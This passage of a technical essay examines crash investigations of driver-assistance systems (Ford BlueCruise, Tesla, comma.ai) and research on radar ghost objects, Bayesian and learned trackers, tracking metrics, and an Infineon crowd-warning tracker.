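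NHTSA's closing document (2026) lists reports on about 25,900 cars and no collisions. Typically, a car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the probe because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

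Rough arithmetic makes the absence of collisions plausible. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds brakes at about 3.4 metres per second squared. A following driver who doesn't slow down in that time gets about 7 metres closer, which is harmless if the gap was 50 metres but dangerous if it was 10.

Radar may have had little to do with these events. Tesla switched from combining radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, so the probe probably covers cars with and without radar in use. NHTSA found that some of the complaint and field data aligned with the switch, but did not say that the switch caused the problem. Complaints to the agency began to rise in November 2021, and many described sunny roads with shadows, which are more likely to confuse a camera than a radar. The Tesla case is therefore evidence of the consequences of false braking, but not of how often radar causes it.

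False braking by a heavy lorry can be more serious. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* describes a probe of about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. As of mid-2023, NHTSA had 18 complaints of emergency braking without an obstacle and had reported no crashes. Some trucks came to a complete stop in their lane, becoming the kind of obstacle that Ford's cruise control ignores. Land Line does not name the sensors that triggered the braking, so the case is not evidence for or against radar.

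The Tesla probe found no collisions among tens of thousands of cars with reports, while Ford's missed detections contributed to deaths. This is weak evidence for braking more readily, at least gently, because the probes rely on reports rather than rates per mile, and a Ford without the rule might brake more often or harder than the Teslas did.

### What NHTSA and the NTSB made of it

NHTSA opened its preliminary inquiry into BlueCruise in April 2024, after the two fatal crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA25001, on 17 January 2025. The investigation covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. NHTSA also looked at other Ford and Lincoln models with similar cruise control, and Ford put the total at about 2.5 million vehicles.

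Across all these models, NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports. Besides the fatal crashes, it identified four frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two of them involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise. Many of the other reports described cruise control that failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so the driver had to brake hard or the emergency system activated. Not all of these reports concern the 62 mph rule, since some involve slow vehicles rather than stationary ones, and NHTSA gives no breakdown by speed. The agency concluded that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be factors in the collisions.

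The NTSB, which adopted its findings on 31 March 2026, put more weight on the drivers. It named the San Antonio driver's distraction, probably by the navigation screen, as the probable cause. He had a clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, but looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds. In Philadelphia, it named the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It found that both drivers relied too much on the automation. It also listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and the driver's speed and Ford's weak integration of speed control as contributing factors in Philadelphia.

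BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera, but its alerts began only after the driver had looked away for five seconds, and a brief glance at the road reset the timer. It also could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in front of the road. The NTSB asked Ford to fix these weaknesses, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, and to limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. It did not ask Ford to change the rule on stationary vehicles.

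Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, and that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures. The company called alcohol a key factor in the crashes. The impaired driver in Philadelphia was driving the Ford, but the one in San Antonio was in the stopped Honda. Ford also said that BlueCruise version 1.4 and later already requires emergency braking to be on.

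A system can have a safety problem without having a defect in Ford's sense. Cruise control that, at 70 mph, ignores a stopped car ahead is working as Ford designed it, so the hazard falls under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Under ISO 21448, approaching a stopped car at high speed would be a triggering condition.

NHTSA, unlike the NTSB, can order a recall. In spring 2026 it said it had three investigations into BlueCruise pending, according to Shepardson of Reuters. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the agency has since reached any decision on EA25001.

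### How much evidence stood behind the system

Ford knew before the crashes about the conditions in which the system fails, because it had written a rule for them. Outside testers were less likely to find them. When Ford built these cars, the US government's rating programme tested emergency braking against a stopped car at up to 25 mph and collision warnings at up to 45 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by insurers, tested at up to 25 mph, and the European rating programme Euro NCAP at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all of these tests, but their speeds were below the one at which the rule starts to apply.

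They also examined emergency functions, not cruise control. Euro NCAP began rating cruise control in 2024, and its October 2025 protocol includes approaches to a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). American rating programmes still do not test cruise control. A new US rule will require emergency braking to activate at higher speeds, but most cars do not have to comply until September 2029.

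Ford's crash data was also incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. Its remote data collection did not transmit airbag deployments. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported to NHTSA 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, and Ford reported 35. The NTSB attributes part of this gap to Tesla's better data collection, so a low number of reported crashes is weak evidence that a known limitation is harmless.

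### A learned system with the same kind of crash

In September 2026 NHTSA opened a probe of comma.ai, which sells an add-on driver assistance device for existing cars. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that uses trained networks. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports five crashes into stopped vehicles, with 11 people injured. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), NHTSA's description also includes slow vehicles. One of the crashes appears to be one in Louisiana in February 2026, when a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car standing in a lane with its warning lights on. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers.

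The accounts of the probe do not establish whether openpilot used radar data in any of the five crashes, or whether a network missed the stopped vehicles or a later step discarded them. The device connects to the car's internal data network, as 快科技 describes in *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), and works with more than 350 models from different makers. Such a connection could give software access to a car's own radar. The probe shows that trained software can be involved in the same kind of crash as Ford's, but it cannot yet show that the causes are the same.

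Comma.ai warns on its website that a stationary vehicle in the lane can affect the cruise control's performance. It also says it limits how hard openpilot can brake, so the driver may still need to brake even when the system detects the vehicle in time.

### What the driver needs to know

The Mach-E owner's manual is less specific about cruise control. It warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system and that drivers must keep their eyes on the road. According to the NTSB, it does not mention that above 65 mph the cruise control will not slow down for stationary vehicles. The manual states that emergency braking works up to the car's top speed for both moving and stationary vehicles, with a caution about vehicles without tail lights at night. A careful reader could conclude that the car will usually brake for a stopped vehicle on the motorway.

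Experience can reinforce that belief, because the cruise control stops behind traffic it has detected moving and, at lower speeds, can respond to cars that were already stopped. A driver who has watched it do both has no reason to suspect that the behaviour changes at 62 mph. NHTSA notes that people who reported a lack of braking often had not expected it.

A driver who knows that a car using BlueCruise will not slow for a stopped vehicle can brake at once, without first waiting to see whether the car does. Ford has repeatedly said that BlueCruise does not avoid crashes or replace the driver's attention, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. By that reasoning, an attentive driver does not need a list of situations the system cannot handle. This is right about the driver's duty, but it ignores how people decide when to look away and how soon to brake.

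Because Ford chose this exclusion deliberately, the manual should at least warn drivers about it specifically. The car could also warn the driver whenever the exclusion applies. NHTSA is already examining a related duty at Tesla. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a system that may fail to detect that poor visibility has degraded it and to warn the driver. Ford's software could determine when the exclusion applies from the car's speed alone, whereas Tesla's has to infer its own degradation from camera images, which is difficult.

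Still, information alone would probably not have prevented the two crashes. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either, and it considers warnings less effective than designs that keep drivers engaged. A dashboard message that appears whenever the car exceeds 62 mph would be on for much of a motorway trip, and drivers would soon stop noticing it.

Ford could instead restrict hands-free driving to speeds at which the cruise control responds to stopped vehicles. BlueCruise currently allows hands-free driving up to 80 mph, but NHTSA puts the limit for that response at 62 mph. The NTSB has similarly recommended that the US Department of Transportation develop guidelines that set maximum speeds according to what the whole system can do. The restriction would make BlueCruise much less useful on American highways, where a car held to 62 mph would often be slower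 than the traffic around it.

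## Ghost objects and dense clutter: measuring where trackers fail

The bridges and signs behind Ford's rule are real objects, and the radar detects them roughly where they are. A ghost object is harder to rule out because it appears where there is nothing, moves like a road user and can last for many frames. Researchers have measured how often trained detectors confuse ghosts with real road users, and how well trackers perform in dense clutter. Most published scores are averages over scenes of very different difficulty, so they need careful reading.

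### How a guardrail makes a second car

At wavelengths of a few millimetres, many surfaces that look rough to the eye, such as a plastered wall, reflect radar partly like a mirror. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) sorts the resulting ghosts by the number of bounces and by whether the last bounce was off the object or the reflecting surface.

Suppose a car is 30 metres straight ahead and closing at 5 metres per second, and a guardrail runs parallel to the road 4 metres to the side. Geometry gives four paths for the echo:

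| Path of the wave | Direction of arrival | Measured distance | Measured closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, car, radar (the real echo) | Straight ahead | 30.0 m | 5.0 m/s |
| Radar, rail, car, radar | Straight ahead | 30.5 m | 4.9 m/s |
| Radar, car, rail, radar | 15° to the side | 30.5 m | 4.9 m/s |
| Radar, rail, car, rail, radar | 15° to the side | 31.0 m | 4.8 m/s |

The radar cannot detect from the travel time or the angle of arrival that the path had a corner in it, so the last path places a car at the mirror image of the real one, 4 metres behind the rail. The ghost's speed is plausible because a mirror image moves as steadily as the object. A pedestrian walking towards a wall has a ghost walking towards the same wall from the other side.

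A ghost that appears behind a guardrail may do little harm, but a vehicle can also act as the mirror. If the side of a lorry in the next lane is 2.3 metres from the car's centre line, the ghost of the car ahead appears 4.6 metres to the side, in the lorry's lane and in front of the lorry. A lane-change function would treat that space as occupied.

Filtering out stationary echoes does not remove these ghosts. Kraus and colleagues point out that moving objects and their reflections pass the radar's threshold more easily because few other echoes share their speed. Ghosts of moving objects are therefore more common than ghosts of parked ones.

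Some ghosts are useful because they reveal hidden road users. Waves that bounce off the road can reach a car hidden behind another one, and the angle is so flat that the echo appears almost exactly where the hidden car is. Waves can also reach a road user around a corner by bouncing off a wall. Software that deletes every indirect reflection would delete these detections too.

### A data set with labelled ghosts

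Kraus and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, recorded a pedestrian or cyclist moving away from a parked test car and back again, close to reflecting surfaces such as house walls, metal containers, parked cars, a concrete kerb and a guardrail. The data set has 111 recordings from 21 locations, totalling 71 minutes and about 35 million radar points. Roughly 600,000 of the points belong to real road users and 100,000 to ghosts. People labelled these points by hand, using a tool that calculated where each reflection should appear.

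The group then trained two kinds of detector and tested them at locations that were not in the training data. One uses a single network to find objects directly, and the other labels each point and then clusters the points. When the detectors had to find only real road users, both reached an average precision of 87 out of 100. When they also had to recognise ghosts, they scored 57 and 55 on the ghosts, and their scores on real road users fell to 80 and 78. Full mirror images, the last row of the table above, were among the hardest to recognise. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) describes an earlier test in which about 53% of the points the network labelled as ghosts were ghosts, and the network found 56% of all ghosts.

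Speed was the main clue. Without it, the network classified most ghost points as background. Its score for labelling real points dropped from about 95 to 60, and its score for ghosts whose last bounce was on the wall fell below 5.

The group also tested detectors trained without ghost labels, as would be normal for a network trained on ordinary road data. Ghosts caused 36% to 59% of false alarms, depending on the detector. The most common type was a ghost directly behind the real object (the second row of the table). This error is mild for emergency braking, since the car would brake for the real object anyway, but more serious for a tracker, because the track can jump to the ghost when the real echo briefly disappears.

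These percentages come from scenes chosen for their reflections, so they do not give the rate in ordinary driving. They also depend on how many other mistakes a detector makes. The single network had the smaller ghost share partly because it produced more false alarms from background points. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) uses a more direct measure for lidar, the percentage of ghosts that the detector reports as pedestrians.

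The data set contains little information about crowds. The group created scenes with several road users by overlaying two to five recordings from the same location, taking care that labelled objects did not overlap. In these composites, people do not block one another from the radar's view, and echoes do not merge.

Newer methods are designed to use ghosts instead of discarding them. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025) treats any radar point outside the walls of a road tunnel as a reflection and traces it back to the vehicle that caused it. Several vehicle positions can produce the same ghost, so the method must choose among them. *RISE* (2025) uses the ghosts of a moving person to locate the reflecting surfaces in a room. Neither method transfers easily to an open street, where a radar point behind a parked van could be either a ghost or a real child.

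### A tracker that models every point

A trained detector learns what clutter looks like from labelled recordings, whereas a Bayesian tracker starts from an explicit model of how objects and clutter produce radar points and revises its probabilities with each frame. *PiVoT*, a Bayesian tracker from July 2026, needs no training data.

In PiVoT's model, the number of points from an object that exists and is not hidden follows a Poisson distribution with an average specific to that object, for example five for a car. The points scatter around the object's centre in an ellipse that represents its size. The number of clutter points also follows a Poisson distribution, as in the gate example, and in the simplest case these points are spread evenly over the scene. PiVoT estimates each object's position, speed, size and average point count, along with the origin of every point.

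For one object in clutter, the probability that a given point belongs to the object is approximately

a / (a + c)

where a is the density of points expected from the object at that spot, weighted by the probability that the object exists and is detectable, and c is the density of clutter. Suppose the object returns five points on average, scattered with a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction, and has a weight of 0.9. With 0.02 clutter points per square metre, a point at the object's centre belongs to it with a probability of 97%, and a point 3 metres away with 28%. At ten times the clutter, the figures fall to 78% and 4%.

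If a second object is nearby, its expected density is added to the denominator, and each point is shared between the two objects. This is a form of the data association problem, which becomes harder as the ellipses overlap. Since the tracker also estimates size and point count, one wide person can fit the points from two people standing side by side about as well as two separate people can.

To find new objects, the tracker covers the whole scene with small candidate objects that compete for points. In one simulated frame, 47 of the 1,312 initial candidates remained after 24 rounds. In the part of the scene that the paper shows, only the true objects had an existence probability above 0.1. Sometimes two candidates converge on the same car, and the suggested remedy is to drop a new candidate that is very close to another object. In a crowd, this could also remove a child who steps out beside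 a parent.

### What a missed frame does to a track

In its simulations, PiVoT first reports a track when the existence probability exceeds 0.8, stops reporting it below 0.3 and deletes it below 0.03.

Suppose a track has existence probability r, and an object that exists is detectable with probability p. If a frame brings no points from the object's position, there are two main explanations. Either the object does not exist, with probability 1 − r, or it exists but is hidden, with probability r(1 − p). The new existence probability is the share of the second explanation:

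r(1 − p) / (1 − r + r(1 − p)) = r(1 − p) / (1 − rp)

This follows from *PiVoT*'s existence formula when a visible object would return many points. The result depends heavily on p:

| Frames in a row without points | p = 0.9 (object should be visible) | p = 0.3 (object is probably hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The track disappears from the output after the second missed frame if p = 0.9, and after the ninth if p = 0.3. PiVoT also lowers r slightly before each frame to allow for objects that leave the scene, so r actually falls a little faster. A motorcycle that passes behind a van therefore stays on the list only if the software lowers p for it, for instance because the van's track lies between the radar and the motorcycle.

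Setting p too low also keeps a road user who has left on the list for nine frames, or almost a second at ten frames per second. In dense traffic, one object is nearly always blocking another, so a tracker with a low p accumulates stale tracks.

Weak reflectors need another correction. If a pedestrian returns one point per frame on average, 37% of frames will contain no points from them even when they are fully visible. With p = 0.9, one empty frame should then lower the existence probability only from 0.9 to about 0.80. A tracker that applies the figure for cars to pedestrians will drop them too early.

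A ghost's existence probability rises towards 1 because its points arrive frame after frame in a compact group. In effect, this probability measures whether there is a steady source of points, and a reflection is such a source. PiVoT removes ghosts in a separate step afterwards. It looks for pairs of tracks that move like mirror images, where one is farther away, younger and has fewer points. It then checks whether the reflection point lies on a stationary object that it is also tracking, such as a barrier.

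This rule is transparent and needs no ghost labels, but it works only if the tracker is also tracking the real object. If a van hides the real cyclist, the ghost has no match and is not removed. The rule also misses ghosts directly behind an object, which caused the most false alarms in the Mercedes-Benz data, because they are not mirror images across the wall. PiVoT may absorb some of them into the real object's ellipse.

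Guardrails can create false moving objects without any mirror effect. The part of the rail directly beside the car has almost no radial speed, and as the car drives on, the next part of the rail takes its place. This can produce a track that resembles a vehicle keeping pace with the car. PiVoT rejects such tracks unless there is other evidence of independent motion.

The host would also need to know whether existence probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about eight in ten tracks rated 0.8 are real. The published comparisons do not test this. An existence probability also does not describe the scene as a whole, whereas a people tracker from the chipmaker Infineon reports when a room has become too crowded.

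### Simulated clutter and real roads

In simulation, where they could control the clutter, the researchers compared PiVoT with two other Bayesian trackers that use the same kind of Poisson model. The table compares PiVoT with the one that did better in heavy clutter, a version of the Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture (PMBM) filter with a coarse clustering step.

| Objects in the scene | Clutter points per frame | PiVoT: missed / false objects per frame | PMBM: missed / false objects per frame |
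|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 25 | 47 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 1.0 |
| 11 to 25 | 1,575 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 2.4 / 0.5 |
| 21 to 50 | 473 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 2.3 / 0.9 |
| 42 to 99 | 1,575 | 3.2 / 0.4 | 18.5 / 2.5 |

These counts come from the published GOSPA scores. GOSPA adds the position errors of the objects a tracker found to a fixed penalty for each missed or false object, so dividing by the penalty recovers the counts. In the hardest scene, PiVoT missed between 3% and 8% of the objects and took 0.3 seconds per frame on a laptop, compared with 40 seconds for PMBM. PMBM had an advantage because it received the true clutter rate.

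The simulated points came from the same Poisson model that the trackers assume. The test therefore shows that PiVoT solves the model well, but not that the model fits real roads, where guardrail echoes recur in the same places.

*PiVoT*'s second test used RadarScenes, a public set of recordings from real traffic, for a comparison with RadarGNN, a trained network from 2023. As published, RadarGNN produced many false alarms, so the researchers also tuned its thresholds, once to balance errors and once to limit false alarms. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that are reported.

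| Test recordings | PiVoT | RadarGNN as published | RadarGNN, balanced | RadarGNN, few false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 84% | 62% | 69% | 81% |
| Recall | 76% | 78% | 78% | 74% |
| Missed objects per frame | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| False objects per frame | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

A hand-written model can evidently match a trained network on this data, and it ran about six times faster on a laptop processor. The comparison is not quite even, because PiVoT carries information from frame to frame, while RadarGNN processes each half-second of data separately but also uses the strength of each echo. RadarGNN also dates from 2023 and no longer represents the best that trained networks can do, and *PiVoT* does not claim to beat the state of the art.

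The test covers only moving road users, so it provides no evidence about stopped cars like those in the BlueCruise crashes. PiVoT also reports an object only after two or three frames of consistent motion, and most of its misses are objects that have just come into view. At a quarter of a second per frame, the delay is up to three quarters of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 10 metres. Brühl and colleagues object to filters that lose weak echoes in exchange for fewer false alarms, because such filters are not sufficient when a system must guarantee a low failure rate.

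### Pedestrians and close neighbours

The trained trackers of 2025 and 2026 have trouble with the same objects. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking*, Cheng and Cao (2025) trained a network on the radar's grid of distance and angle, before thresholding reduces it to points. They mounted a radar and a camera on a tripod and recorded a person and a car in a parking lot, then a campus street and a busy intersection in light rain.

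In the parking lot, the radar-only tracker missed 22% of all objects, and nearly all of the misses were people. Cheng and Cao list 21.7% for the person and 0.2% for the car in the first scenario. These figures add up to the total, so each appears to be a share of all objects rather than of its own class. If the person and the car were both in view most of the time, the tracker missed the person in more than 40% of frames.

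At the intersection, the radar-only tracker missed 32% of objects. Rain had little effect on it. It mainly missed people and vehicles close together near the sensor, whose echoes overlapped, and pedestrians whose echoes disappeared beside those of cars. Adding the camera cut the misses to 0.3%, but false objects rose from almost none to 4.5%. The reference positions came from an earlier method for combining radar and camera by the same two researchers, with manual corrections, which probably makes the combined tracker look more accurate than it is.

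In *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions*, Xu, Hedemalm and colleagues (2026) describe a hybrid tracker. A trained network detects objects, and a hand-written Kalman filter then uses radar points to correct their estimated speed and to keep tracks alive when the network misses an object. They tested it on recordings from lorries, in which half of the labelled objects are more than 75 metres away.

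When Xu and colleagues let radar points keep unmatched tracks alive, correct detections rose from 33,948 to 38,446, but the points also brought in clutter. False objects rose from 12,126 to 12,861, and identity switches, where a track changes from one object to another, rose from 5,157 to 6,378. A stricter matching rule, which compares positions both forwards and backwards in time, then cut the switches to 3,716.

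The method also discards all radar points within 15 metres of the lorry. It combines several scans, and because radar does not measure sideways motion, the points of crossing objects smear, especially at close range. The radar therefore does not help detect a pedestrian crossing right in front of the lorry.

### What the usual scores measure

The most common tracking score, MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy), subtracts all errors from 1:

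MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / real objects

For Cheng and Cao's radar at the intersection, this gives 1 − 0.3165 − 0.0005 − 0.0012, or 68%. The formula gives a missed pedestrian the same weight as a false object beside the road, although the host would respond very differently to the two. A companion score, MOTP, is the average position error, which was 0.62 metres for the radar and 1.52 metres for the camera. It excludes objects that the tracker never found.

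MOTA also depends on the confidence threshold above which the tracker reports an object. AMOTA, which Xu and colleagues use, averages a similar score over many thresholds. At each level of recall r, with P real objects, it computes

1 − (switches + false objects + missed objects − (1 − r)P) / (rP)

and sets negative results to zero. The term (1 − r)P excuses the misses that a recall of r implies. With 100 real objects, a recall of 50%, 10 false objects and 5 switches, the score is 1 − 15/50, or 70%. The average makes trackers easier to compare, but a car runs with one threshold, and the score at that threshold can be much better or worse.

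Averaging over object classes also hides failures. Xu and colleagues report an overall AMOTA of 33.3, up from 26.6 for the tracker they started from. The new score is the mean of seven class scores, which range from 0 for buses to 56 for motorcycles, with bicycles at 17. The motorcycle score fell by 3 points while the overall score rose.

The averaging method can change which tracker scores higher. On the RadarScenes test recordings, *PiVoT* and RadarGNN both sorted individual points into moving objects and background. PiVoT has the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, when every frame counts equally (0.81 against 0.79), but RadarGNN leads when all points are pooled (0.86 against 0.84). Pooling gives more weight to frames with many points, so one possible reason is that PiVoT does less well in busy scenes. This cannot be checked from the published figures, which are not split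 by the number of objects in a frame.

### Splitting the results

Suppose two trackers each face 1,000 pedestrians, most of whom walk alone:

| Situation | Pedestrians | Missed by tracker A | Missed by tracker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 800 | 2% | 5% |
| One close neighbour | 150 | 10% | 8% |
| In a group | 50 | 50% | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 5.6% | 5.8% |

Tracker A has the better average but misses half of the people in groups. A developer who saw only the last row would choose it. Splitting the results lets the developer measure how often it fails in crowds.

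For radar, the spacing between objects should be measured relative to what the sensor can resolve. With a resolution of 5 degrees, a cell is 4.4 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres and 0.9 metres wide at 10 metres, so two people 1 metre apart are less than a quarter of a cell apart at 50 metres and more than one cell apart at 10 metres. Dividing each object's distance to its nearest neighbour by the cell width gives a density measure that works at every range and for different radars.

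With labelled points, a developer can measure clutter around each object by counting the points within a few metres that belong to no road user and dividing by the area. The result can be compared directly with the clutter densities that fill a tracker's gate. Counting clutter per frame is less useful because a frame can have little clutter on the road but a lot along the guardrail, where a cyclist may be riding.

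Tracking results are easiest to split by distance, and the split matters because performance gains can vary with range. Xu and colleagues' gain over the earlier tracker grew from 5 points within 50 metres to 8 points from 50 to 100 metres and 13 points from 100 to 150 metres. They also split results by weather and found that, contrary to their expectation, their tracker did worse than the earlier one in snow, scoring 17.8 against 20.0.

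The snow result also shows that splitting the data leaves small samples. The earlier tracker made 34 identity switches in snow and 2,454 in clear weather, so the recordings probably contain little snow, and the difference could be due to chance. If a tracker misses 5 of 50 pedestrians in groups, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Even if it misses none of the 50, the rate could be as high as 6%.

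Counting frames instead of pedestrians makes the sample look larger than it is. At ten frames per second, one person hidden for three seconds adds 30 missed frames from a single event. Because consecutive misses delete a track, a useful breakdown also lists the longest gaps for each level of density, clutter and distance, and the number of separate encounters they come from.

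## An Infineon people tracker that reports when a room is too crowded

Splitting test results by density shows a developer where a tracker fails, but the host also needs to detect, while driving, whether the current scene is difficult. Ott, Servadei and colleagues (2022), from the chipmaker Infineon and the Technical University of Munich, describe a tracker that tries to do this in *Uncertainty-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robust Radar Tracking*. They trained a network to adjust a radar tracker to the room it is in and to warn when there are too many people for reliable tracking. The radar works indoors, over about 5 metres, so its figures do not carry over to a road.

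### A network that adjusts the tracker

The tracker is conventional and uses an unscented Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter that can handle nonlinear relationships, such as the one between a measured angle and a position in the room. Its performance depends on a few settings, including the gate size and the assumed uncertainties of the motion (Q) and the measurement (R). An expert normally chooses these settings once, using recordings in which the true positions are known.

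With a predicted variance of 1, raising the measurement noise variance R from 0.25 to 4 cuts the Kalman gain from 0.8 to 0.2. The lower R suits a clean signal, and the higher one suits a room where moving curtains disturb the measurements.

Ott and colleagues let a network choose the settings from the radar image. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and receives a score, called the reward, for each result. The reward comes from *Scene-adaptive radar tracking with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers:

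reward = − [ relative error in the number of people + average of (1 − p) ]

p is the likelihood, capped at 1, that the filter's estimate gives to a person's true position. A perfect tracker scores 0. Suppose the tracker reports four people in a room of five, and p is 0.7 for each of the four. The count is off by 20% and the average position penalty is 0.3, so the reward is −0.5. Missing the fifth person doesn't add to the position penalty, because the average covers only as many people as the tracker reports.

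The method trains two networks together, an actor that chooses the settings and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Once the radar is in use, the true positions are unknown, so the reward can't be computed and the warning uses the critic's estimate instead.

### How several predictions become a warning

The critic ends in several prediction heads, small output networks that share one body and each estimate the future reward. Each training batch updates a random selection of heads, so every head learns from somewhat different data. Their estimates should agree in familiar scenes and spread apart in unfamiliar ones. Ensembles for classification and angle estimation rely on the same effect.

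Ott and colleagues also give the heads a measure of how difficult the scene is. The radar image is a grid of distance and angle, and the brightness of each cell shows the strength of the echo. Before forming the image, the software subtracts the average over successive chirps, which removes furniture and other static objects. Most of the remaining brightness should come from moving people, and in the recordings both the average brightness and its spread rose with the number of people. The spread also rises when a strong echo is next to a weak one, which is when masking is likely.

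For each head, the software draws a random vector from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the image's brightness, and adds it to the head's input. The heads' inputs therefore vary more in a bright, uneven image, and their estimates spread further apart. Part of their disagreement comes from this added noise, not from gaps in the training data.

The warning threshold is

c = μ + α σ

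where μ is the mean of the heads' predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α is a number the designer chooses. A small α catches more crowded scenes at the cost of more false warnings. The paper does not spell out which value the software compares with c. The likeliest reading is that μ and σ summarise the predictions over many scenes, and that a frame triggers the warning when its own prediction lies above c.

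### Five rooms and a 35% better reward

The group recorded 200,000 frames in five rooms with zero to five people, using Infineon's 60 GHz radar chips. At ten frames per second, that is about five and a half hours of data, in 35-second recordings. Three cameras and image-recognition software supplied the people's true positions. The group used three rooms for training and two for testing.

The radar has three receiving antennas but uses only two to measure horizontal angle. At the usual antenna spacing, two antennas can only separate people who are roughly 60 degrees apart. The radar therefore separates people mainly by distance, with a resolution of 15 centimetres, and will usually merge two people at the same distance.

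In the test rooms, the learned settings improved the reward by 35% over an expert's fixed settings. They also beat two general methods for training networks to adapt to new tasks, MAML and Reptile, by 16%. In one example, the error in sideways position fell from 1.94 to 1.45. The paper gives no unit, but if these are metres, the error is still large for a radar with a range of 5 metres.

The group measured the reward in the test rooms after every training round and reported these peak values, so the test rooms helped select the result. Doubling the reward's weight during training improved the best test reward from −0.58 to −0.51, a 12% gain that is close to the whole margin over MAML and Reptile.

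The comparison with fixed settings also depends on how well the expert chose them. *Robust Unscented Kalman Filtering via Recurrent Meta-Adaptation of Sigma-Point Weights* (Majewski, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a network that adjusts the same kind of filter in a simulated radar task with frequent outliers.

| Filter | Average position error, conditions as in training | Unseen manoeuvres and stronger outliers |
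|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed settings | 105.0 m | 196.0 m |
| Fixed settings after an automated search | 17.8 m | 49.7 m |
| Settings chosen by a network | 6.3 m | 44.6 m |

Searching for better fixed settings removed 83% of the error without a network. The network's advantage over those tuned settings was 65% in familiar conditions but only 10% in unfamiliar ones. The method does not include a warning, which would have been most useful in unfamiliar conditions.

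*Learning Adaptive Parameter Policies for Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering* (Straka, Giraldo-Grueso and Zanetti, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning to set filter parameters in simulation. One fixed value was as accurate as the learned policy, but nobody could have known in advance which one. The training signal compares each measurement with the filter's own prediction, so it needs no true positions. That could help on the road, where true positions are expensive to obtain. The paper leaves robustness to unfamiliar conditions for future work.

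### Reading an F1 score of 72%

Ott and colleagues expected their tracker to cope with up to three people, so they labelled scenes with four or five as out-of-distribution. The warning reached a best F1 score of 72%, at α = 0.17. Here precision is the share of warnings that are right, recall is the share of crowded frames that trigger one, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

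The data have about the same number of frames for each head count, so about a third of the frames are crowded. A device that warned on every frame would have 100% recall and 33% precision, which gives an F1 of 50%. An F1 of 72% is a little less than halfway from that baseline to a perfect score.

The paper does not give precision and recall separately, and very different combinations of the two can produce the same F1. The table shows three possibilities for 1,000 frames, 333 of them crowded.

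| Recall | Precision | F1 | Crowded frames missed | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 72% | 133 | 22 |
| 72% | 72% | 72% | 93 | 93 |
| 95% | 58% | 72% | 17 | 230 |
| 100% (always warns) | 33% | 50% | 0 | 667 |

When precision and recall are equal, the warning misses more than a quarter of the crowded frames and goes off in 14% of the others. A designer who wanted a safety function would probably prefer the row with 95% recall, while one who wanted people to keep using the product might prefer the row with 60% recall. F1 is a poor basis for this choice because it gives equal weight to missed crowds and false warnings.

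F1 also depends on how common crowded scenes are. If only 1 frame in 100 were crowded, and the warning still caught 72% of crowded frames and went off in 14% of the others, 1,000 frames would produce about 7 correct warnings and 139 false ones. Precision would fall to 5% and F1 to 9%. An experiment with evenly split head counts doesn't show this effect.

The score also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. At ten frames per second, 93 missed frames could be many brief gaps that smoothing over a second would fill, or a single stretch of more than nine seconds in which the tracker fails without warning. The test data come from only two rooms and, if each room in the dataset contributed equally, contain roughly 230 recordings, about 76 of them crowded.

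### Does the warning follow the tracking error?

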